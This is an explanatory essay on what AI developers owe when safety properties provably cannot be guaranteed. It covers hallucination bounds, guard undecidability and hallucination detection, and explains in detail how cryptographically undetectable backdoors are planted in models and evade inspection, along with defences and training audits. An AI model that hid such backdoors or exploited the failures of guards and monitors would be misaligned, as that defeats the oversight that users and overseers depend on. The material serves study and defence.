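# What duties remain when a safety property of AI provably cannot be guaranteed

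## What does it mean to prove that safety cannot be guaranteed?

Researchers have proved that no one can guarantee certain safety properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in general. These include freedom from false statements, freedom from backdoors (hidden changes that alter a model's behaviour when a secret trigger appears), resistance to misuse, and alignment, meaning that a system follows specified human intentions or principles. Companies, courts and regulators then have to settle what a developer still owes when it cannot promise the outcome. In these disputes, "cannot" may mean that a theorem rules the outcome out, that engineers do not yet know how to achieve it, or that it would cost more than the developer will pay.

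A state court in Georgia faced a version of the problem in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. This claim was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the journalist recognised it as one within 90 minutes. Walters still sued for defamation, arguing that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate.

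*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the three independent grounds on which Walters lost. One was that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. Another was that Walters had nothing to recover, having conceded that he suffered no actual damage. The third, fault, matters most here. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability applies regardless of how much care the defendant took. The court wrote that holding a publisher liable merely because it knows it can err "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence".

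Lawyers make a similar distinction between duties of result and duties of conduct. Someone who owes a duty of result breaches it whenever the promised outcome does not occur, while someone who owes a duty of conduct breaches it only by failing to take proper care towards the outcome. Walters wanted to hold OpenAI responsible for a result, but the court examined the company's conduct. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output.

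That reasoning would apply whether false output were mathematically unavoidable or merely expensive to prevent, but the difference may well decide other cases. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, anticipates expert testimony that no design can remove every risk of libel, or that a company could do so only by dropping very valuable features. The first claim needs a proof, or at least a serious engineering argument, while the second needs a judgment about what the features are worth.

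### Four kinds of impossibility

A guarantee is an assurance that a property holds in every case within a stated scope, so even a long record of good test results is not a guarantee. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a stated kind can achieve a stated property under stated assumptions. It applies only to the methods, property and assumptions it states. *Impossibility theorems in AI*, on Mario Brcic's website, quotes a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton that someone who learns that no method of type X solves a problem should look hard at methods outside X. Lipton adds that people who prove such theorems are often "not very careful about X".

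Impossibility proofs are older than AI. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions unsettled, and a few years later Alan Turing found yes-or-no questions that no algorithm can answer. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) review more than forty results relevant to AI and sort them by mechanism into deduction, induction, indistinguishability, tradeoffs and intractability. They see most of these results as cases where something small has to capture something larger, as when finite proofs have to capture infinitely many truths, or finite data the many explanations that fit it. Their table also records whether each result has been proved, and some have not. They mark "unexplainability", the claim that no explanation of certain AI decisions can be both fully accurate and comprehensible, as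 unproven, and the "uncontrollability" of AI as loosely proved, under degenerate conditions.

Four kinds of result matter for the duties of AI developers, and two of them are undecidability and intractability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however much time and memory the algorithm has. A problem is intractable if an algorithm could solve it in principle but would need more computation than anyone can supply. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent as a language model coupled to a general computing device, and examines whether a given agent will ever run a dangerous program. With no limits on the computation, the question is undecidable. With limits on the context, the values and the running time, it is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that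 a computer with a modest amount of memory can solve. On the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no method solves all such problems in a feasible time. Real computers are finite, so strictly speaking, the PSPACE-completeness result applies to real products and the undecidability result does not.

A statistical lower bound is a minimum error rate for any method that learns from a given type of data. Unlike the other kinds of result, it gives a number, and researchers have proved one for hallucination. The last kind of result holds only if a cryptographic assumption is true. Cryptographers build codes on problems that they believe, mostly without proof, no feasible computer can solve. Under such an assumption, an efficient filter for harmful content need not exist even where a slow, perfect one does. If someone found a fast way to solve the problems, the theorem would still be valid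 but would no longer imply anything about filters. Brcic and Yampolskiy's scheme has no separate category for these conditional results, which are closest to intractability.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Most claims that no one can verify AI safety in general go back to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program D could always decide this correctly. Someone could then write a program G that reads any program's code and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G then does the opposite, looping forever if D's output is "halts" and stopping if it is "loops". When G is run on its own code, D's output about G is wrong in either case, so D cannot exist.

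In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of program behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The proof shows by reduction that a checker for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a version in which a gatekeeper must decide from the code alone whether a program will ever open a safe.

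Suppose a checker C always gets this right. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program T with two steps. T runs M on w, sealed off so that nothing M does has any outside effect. Then T opens the safe. T opens the safe exactly when M halts on w. So anyone could settle whether M halts by handing the text of T to C, without ever running T. Since no one can do that for every M and w, C cannot exist. Any other behaviour can take the place of opening the safe. (If a program that does nothing for ever already has the property in question, the argument runs on the opposite property.)

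If a program violates a prohibition, someone who watches it long enough will see the violation, but some programs that never violate it can't be proved safe by any amount of watching. Pérez-Acle's best illustration is a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when he wrote, is true. He ran it for a million steps, through every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed closed, but this doesn't prove that it would stay closed on the next step.

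The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but programmers can still reach correct and well-founded verdicts on particular programs, and they routinely do. The verifier for eBPF, a type of Linux kernel extension, admits only programs that it can prove safe and refuses the rest, including some that are harmless. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier of a general AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once, but accepts that a single fixed instant of such a system could be checked.

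Brcic and Yampolskiy go too far when they conclude that no one can ever obtain proofs of "100% guarantees of safety". Rice's theorem does not rule out proving a particular program safe. Their better argument is that machines operate in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows, so a proof about code is only as good as its model of the hardware and surroundings. Their milder conclusion, that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable, is more useful.

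Pérez-Acle tested how often the obstacle arises in very small programs. Among all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in his set-up, methods that never certify an unsafe program certified 98.2% as safe. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of them. He then tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat each one within a fixed time budget. The checker that simulated the program for the whole budget was right every time, while the seven faster ones were wrong every time. Results from random toy programs are weak evidence about the code that AI agents write, and Pérez-Acle doesn't claim otherwise. But it is likely that a checker for that code could also do very well on ordinary programs and still fail against an opponent who knows how it works.

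### Five questions for any impossibility theorem

A reader who meets a claim that some kind of AI safety is impossible can put five questions to the theorem behind it.

1. Which systems does it cover?
2. Which property does it rule out?
3. Does it deny success in all cases, or in some?
4. Which assumptions does the proof need?
5. What failure rate, if any, does it imply?

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will never give a user a program that performs a harmful action and will never withhold a harmless program. The company installs a guard, a filter that blocks or passes each output. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite string of text, a guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the policy it enforces is decidable. The company's policy concerns what programs do, so by a version of Rice's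 theorem it is undecidable, and every guard will misclassify infinitely many outputs.

The theorem applies to models that can emit any text of any length. It does not cover a chatbot with a cap on the length of its replies, because such a chatbot has only finitely many possible replies, so a correct list of the forbidden ones exists. However, no algorithm can produce the correct list for every cap, and compiling a particular list might take far too much computation. Those would be separate findings that someone would have to establish for the specific product.

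The theorem rules out a guard that blocks every harmful program and never withholds a harmless one. A company willing to withhold harmless programs can still guarantee that no harmful program gets through, crudely, by blocking all programs. A policy about wording, such as a list of banned phrases, is decidable, so a perfect guard for it exists.

The theorem rules out a guard that is right about every output, but not one that is right about nearly everything users ask for.

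The important assumption is that the guard evaluates the text before anyone runs it. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly by halting a running program just before it takes any of them, as long as the monitor detects every action and can stop it.

The theorem implies infinitely many failures but no minimum failure rate. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of outputs carries more than 1 − δ of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. Such a guard always exists, though no single algorithm can build it for every finite set.

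An average of this kind offers little protection against people who are trying to get forbidden output. Suppose an adversary accounts for a fraction α of all uses and succeeds with probability σ in extracting something forbidden that does at least λ of harm. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however small the guard's error on ordinary traffic. Someone has to measure or estimate these three quantities, because the theorem does not supply them. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever writes a rule of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, should restate it as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. They also call it a moral failure to invoke the impossibility of perfection to shed responsibility, which they present as an ethical argument and not as a consequence of the proof.

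## Must language models state falsehoods?

The theorem about guards implies no minimum failure rate, but researchers have proved a minimum for one type of false statement. This minimum applies to base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as assistants. Most people use assistants, which can decline to answer. Whether an assistant must state falsehoods therefore depends partly on how often its developer will let it say "I don't know".

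### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts that do not follow from any rule or pattern, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed ideal conditions in which the world does not change, the training documents have no errors, and each document contains at most one such fact. They also assumed that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

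Their result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

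hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, n. C measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and F/H is the ratio of true to false statements among plausible statements of the type in question.

If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the facts in further text will be new, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the rest.

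The subtracted terms can cancel the bound. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, shows that under weaker assumptions the error term grows with the size of the training corpus, so the theorem implies nothing for a large enough corpus. Even the stronger version can fail to give a useful bound for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term alone is 300/364, or about 0.82. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the bound is below zero.

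Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, repaired this. Their version, again with 99% probability, allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid reply:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays W is 364, so the second term is only about 0.005. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 18% with 100 million training examples and at least 8% with one million. As the data grow, the bound approaches the 20% that Kalai and colleagues quote. They also describe a method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is nearly the best possible.

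This result is about a base model. The errors fall on people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. Birthdays that appear only once help estimate how often such people will come up, but the model need not get these wrong, since it could memorise them. The share s counts mentions, not people. If 80 of 100 mentions give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 come from 20 different obituaries, s is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The error rate holds for questions that arrive in the same proportions as in the training data, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors.

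The theorem does not make errors unavoidable for facts that recur in the training data, such as the capitals of countries, or for things that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala apply this to references. Most titles appear many times because authors and publishers advertise their work, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing references, and they mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting invented cases. If real cases recur in the data as publications do, that failure was an engineering problem, and the theorem is no excuse for it.

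### Generating an answer and judging one

The 2025 paper derives its bounds from a more general link between producing statements and judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test. It accepts a statement if it would generate it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If J is the share of items that it misjudges and V is the number of valid statements, then

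error rate ≥ 2 × J − V/E − δ.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Each false statement that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. For true statements that the model wrongly rejects, doubling their share of the test gives the total probability that the training distribution assigns to statements below the threshold. A calibrated model assigns about the same total to statements below the threshold, and δ is the difference. True statements account for at most V/E of the model's total, since each has a probability of at most 1/E, and false statements make up the rest.

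For facts with no pattern, a judge can do little better than guess, so J is close to one half, and a model that generates only such facts will nearly always be wrong. In other cases J is high only because the model is poor. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one D. The inequality covers both kinds of failure, but a developer can fix only the second by building a better model.

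### A truth built to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a different argument that covers every computable model, calibrated or not. It defines a formal world by a function f that gives the single correct output for every input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

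Their proof is a relative of the halting-problem argument. List all the models in some computable collection, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now define f so that its value on input sᵢ differs from the outputs of all the models up to hᵢ:

f(sᵢ) ≠ hⱼ(sᵢ) for every j ≤ i.

Every model on the list is then wrong on infinitely many inputs. Model h₀ is wrong on all of them, h₁ on all from s₁ onwards, and so on. More data or a larger network would not help, because the improved model is already on the list. The same argument applies to any single computable model.

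In this proof, Xu and colleagues define the truth, f, after the models, so that it contradicts them. They conclude that hallucination is unavoidable in reality because their formal world is part of the real one. That step is weak, since nothing in the proof connects f to any question a user would ask. Their practical examples are more persuasive. A list of all strings of n characters over a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ entries, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially can't produce it for large n. But a sensible assistant would reply that the list is too long instead of giving a wrong one.

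Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, though one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. They also note that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from another source, such as a database.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. As with guards, infinitely many failures can have a tiny total probability. For example, if 1 is drawn with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, the chance of drawing any number above 20 is less than one in a million, although there are infinitely many such numbers. They prove that some training method can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, with any chosen degree of confidence, whatever the truth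 is. This requires enough training questions, drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, and all the training answers must be acceptable.

"Enough" may be an absurd amount. The method in the proof memorises answers to all short questions. For an alphabet of 27 symbols and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues say that the method is a tool for the proof, not a proposal. Their result still means that a developer whose product makes frequent errors cannot blame the diagonal argument, because that argument is compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero. The result does not remove the bound for one-off facts, which concerns the finite data that developers actually have. Kalai and Vempala add that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

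### Abstention and its price

The 2025 paper, in a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", gives the counterexample of a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system never makes an error, and the bounds don't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

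Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is right with probability q would then score q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive exactly when q exceeds t.

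In the journal version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct answers models lose by abstaining. They put the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to four leading models of late 2025, then repeated the test with a safeguard. The model answered each question twice, independently, and gave its first answer if the two agreed. Otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results without and with the safeguard, as percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

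| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The safeguard removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost, and it needed three runs of the model instead of one. No theorem prevents a developer from accepting these commercial drawbacks, so refusing to accept them is a choice. But even with the safeguard on, the models gave wrong answers to between 9% and 20% of all questions, because a model can make the same mistake in more than one run. Abstention can guarantee that a model states no falsehoods only if the model recognises every case in which it would err.

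Some loss of coverage is unavoidable even in principle. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can list all the permitted statements, any generator that produces only permitted ones must omit infinitely many. No algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic, so a machine that states only arithmetical truths must omit infinitely many of them. The proof does not establish how many of the omitted truths would be useful.

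### Can software detect false statements?

Filtering out a model's errors without changing the model requires a way to detect them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines when a detector can do this. The detector receives an endless stream of true statements from an unknown world, one of a list of candidate worlds, and can check whether the model would make any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it is permanently right about whether the model ever makes a false statement. The paper proves that a detector can succeed exactly when it is possible to identify the true world from the stream, which is impossible for most collections of candidate worlds.

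Suppose, for example, that a model calls every numbered item in a catalogue safe. Either all the items are safe or only those up to some unknown limit are. If the detector keeps receiving true statements about only items 1 to 50, it must eventually report that the model is wrong about the rest, or it would fail if 50 were the limit. Then a true statement about item 51 arrives, and the detector has to start again. If all the items are safe, this can repeat forever without the detector settling on an answer.

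Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the stream also contains false statements labelled as false. The detector can then treat the model as error-free until it meets a labelled falsehood that the model would assert. In practice, experts have to supply the labels, so part of the obstacle becomes the cost of their work. The result also sets no deadline for detection, and it covers whether a model ever errs, not whether a particular answer is false.

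*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats hallucination detection as a statistical hypothesis test and reports that its method performed well in experiments against the leading alternatives. Such a test allows some false alarms and some misses, so it can lower the rate of false statements but not eliminate them.

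### Error rates in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions from economically important fields. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise abstentions, so a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a late-2026 edition of the company's *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

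Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of all the questions correctly. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% and gave no full answer to about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index because it declined to answer more often. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so it was right on at most 66% of the questions. By the same arithmetic, it was wrong on at most 12% and gave no full answer to at least 22%.

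The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. In spring 2026 the lowest rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. A later edition lists 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer. A buyer who looked only at this rate might therefore choose a model that knows very little. Because the questions are deliberately hard, these percentages also don't show how often models make errors in everyday use.

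### What a developer can still do

The most direct remedy is for the model to abstain when it is unsure. A developer can decide how much certainty to require before the model answers, and setting the threshold t makes that decision explicit. A medical service might require more certainty than a quiz game.

Retrieval, in which a model looks up sources before it answers, supplies facts that training did not. Kalai and Vempala note that a fact database can help even if it contains nothing beyond the training data, because a neural network stores facts less reliably. They also see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since software could check the output against the text and discard mismatches. But Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not fully solve the problem, because a model trained under all-or-nothing grading will still tend to guess when the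 search finds nothing.

Calibrated confidence can be a remedy even though calibration forces base models to err, because the word has two meanings here. A base model is calibrated if it generates statements about as often as they occur in real text. An assistant is calibrated in its behaviour if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. If it met a threshold of 90% on every answer, fewer than one answer in ten would be wrong on average. Auditors can test this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues offered the four models 75% or 90% of a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as deducting three or nine points for an error. Without the safeguard, all four scored worse than if they had abstained from every question. This is an engineering failure, and no theorem in this area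 implies that it must continue.

A developer can also narrow the scope of the product. The database with a calculator answers few questions, but its developer could fully guarantee those answers as long as the entries are correct and someone keeps them up to date. The developer of an assistant that answers questions about anything can't guarantee all its answers, but could still guarantee a list of checked ones.

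## Can hidden backdoors and harmful requests always be detected?

Checking answers one by one works when errors are accidental, but less well when someone has hidden the fault on purpose, as with a backdoor in a purchased model or a harmful request disguised as an ordinary one. Researchers have proved that some backdoors would escape every practical test, and that some models would respond to harmful requests that no practical filter could recognise. Most of these proofs rely on cryptography. Some apply to every model, and others only to models built for the proof.

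### Different, but indistinguishable

Two things are computationally indistinguishable if they differ but no efficient test can tell them apart. For example, suppose one string of a million zeros and ones comes from coin tosses, and another comes from a program that expands a secret key of 128 zeros and ones. The two sources are very different, because the program can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Someone with unlimited time could try every key and see whether one of them yields the string. But trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3 × 10³⁸, would take far too long in practice, and cryptographers believe that no shortcut exists for well-designed programs.

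The formal definition compares a test's results on the two sources. Let p be the probability that the test outputs "yes" on a sample from the first source, and q the same probability for the second. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. The sources are indistinguishable if, for every efficient test, the gap |p − q| shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. An inspector who receives a sample from one source or the other, with equal odds, and uses an efficient test to guess which, is right with a probability of at most 1/2 + |p − q|/2, which is close to 1/2 when the key is long.

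### Backdoors that escape inspection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on cases it kept back. It wants to rule out that the company holds a secret key for altering any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

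Their first theorem concerns a bank that can only query the model, by submitting applications and reading the decisions. It shows that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two resulting models differ. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which most of cryptography depends on. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester without the key will almost never come across a valid trigger, and seeing valid examples does not help the tester make more.

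This construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A second theorem covers inspectors who can read the weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who has the weights, the data and the random numbers can't efficiently tell that anything is wrong. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Another assumes that it is hard to find a tightly linked group of points planted in a random graph. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. Developers usually adjust all the weights by further training, and the paper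 leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive that.

Both theorems obstruct general certificates of robustness. A classifier is robust if no small change to an input can flip its decision. Suppose an ideal training method always produced robust classifiers. Each would have a backdoored counterpart in which every input can be changed slightly to flip the decision. A certifier that approved the robust classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones would tell the two apart. The theorems show that no efficient certifier can do this from queries alone or, for the one-layer networks, even with access to the weights. A certifier could still reject nearly everything, or require evidence about how the trainer made the model.

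A buyer who tests a model thoroughly and finds no backdoor has therefore not shown that the model has none. The trainer, however, can know and record which data and random numbers it used. The theorems limit what an outsider can detect, but they don't excuse a developer for failing to control its own training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the second theorem for one class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Then even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage |p − q| of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, that is about one percentage point.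 This bound is weaker than the cryptographic standard, which requires the advantage to become negligible, but no future algorithm could exceed it.

This backdoor lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause a sensitive system to miss something it should flag. Bogdanov and colleagues need a lattice assumption only to prove that nobody else can do this. They also point out that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, though hard to detect, gives its owner no special power, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the owner's.

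This theory is harder to apply to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues report that other researchers have extended backdoors of this kind to a class of networks that includes some language models, using a computationally demanding cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. These constructions are far from practical, and they require even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits. The query theorem applies to the language models that companies sell, but no practical construction yet provably hides a backdoor in them from someone who can read the weights.

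### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, much as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. Its simplest example is a program for addition modulo n that gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of landing on a faulty sum, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without identifying which sums were faulty.

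The method also works for models when the true answers follow a suitable rule. If the rule is nearly linear, the defender can replace the model's answer to a suspect input with an estimate. The defender queries the model at two random points on a line with that input, extrapolates from the two answers, repeats the process and takes the median. This needs no training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n. However, the model must be very accurate. To guarantee a corrected answer to within δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the corrected answer.

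The 2024 paper proves similar results for polynomial rules and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All of these results require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can easily check with fresh examples. They also require the correct answers to follow a rule of the right kind. The defender usually has to assume this, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this type works for every distribution of data. Nobody knows such a rule for the correct answers to arbitrary questions, so these methods do not yet give developers of general assistants any guarantee.

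A defender might instead try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an original function and then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker must produce a backdoored function that differs from the original on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the two functions could swap roles and no defence would work.

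With unlimited computing power, the defender's probability of error is roughly proportional to ε × d, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which the backdoor changes the function's output and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible functions are. A backdoor that changes very little is easier to catch because the defender can infer the original function more accurately from its behaviour on other inputs. With limited computing power, the defender can still win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of manageable size. Decision trees are much easier to defend. If inputs are uniformly random, the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

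Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on how the attacker installs it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can install a secret rule from labelled examples, then training is an efficient way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

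Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. This is good news for defenders, but they need labelled examples of the trigger, which may become available only after an incident or a successful test attack. The result also applies only to reconstructing a backdoor, not to detecting one that nobody suspects. It doesn't cover backdoors that rely on tampering with the weights or the random numbers, as the one-layer backdoors of 2022 do.

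### Securing the training process

Evidence about a model's training might show whether it has a backdoor when inspecting the finished model can't. Proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not be enough, because a backdoor can be hidden in the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the buyer supply these numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes computing the random seed from the dataset, so that the trainer can't simply pick convenient starting weights.

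Cryptographic proofs could in principle cover every step of training, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current systems as costly and difficult to deploy at scale. Some newer work, such as *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proves less. It lets an auditor confirm, without seeing the weights, that a model the trainer has committed to gets a stated score on text the auditor chose, but it does not prove that the trainer carried out the whole training computation correctly.

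Spot checks take less computation. In *PoTS* (2025), an independent auditor checks whether a developer followed its declared recipe, and each check takes a third as long as a training step. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model at every update and replay a random selection of updates. In their largest test, on a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the running time and 11% to the memory.

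Spot checks catch tampering only with some probability. If random replay of 1% of the steps were the only safeguard, someone who tampered with a single step would escape 99% of the time, and someone who tampered with 300 steps would escape about 5% of the time. The fingerprints are meant to improve those odds, since a change to only a few weights should show up in them. Liu and Sharma must also assume that the trainer can't forge the output of the sealed program that keeps the record.

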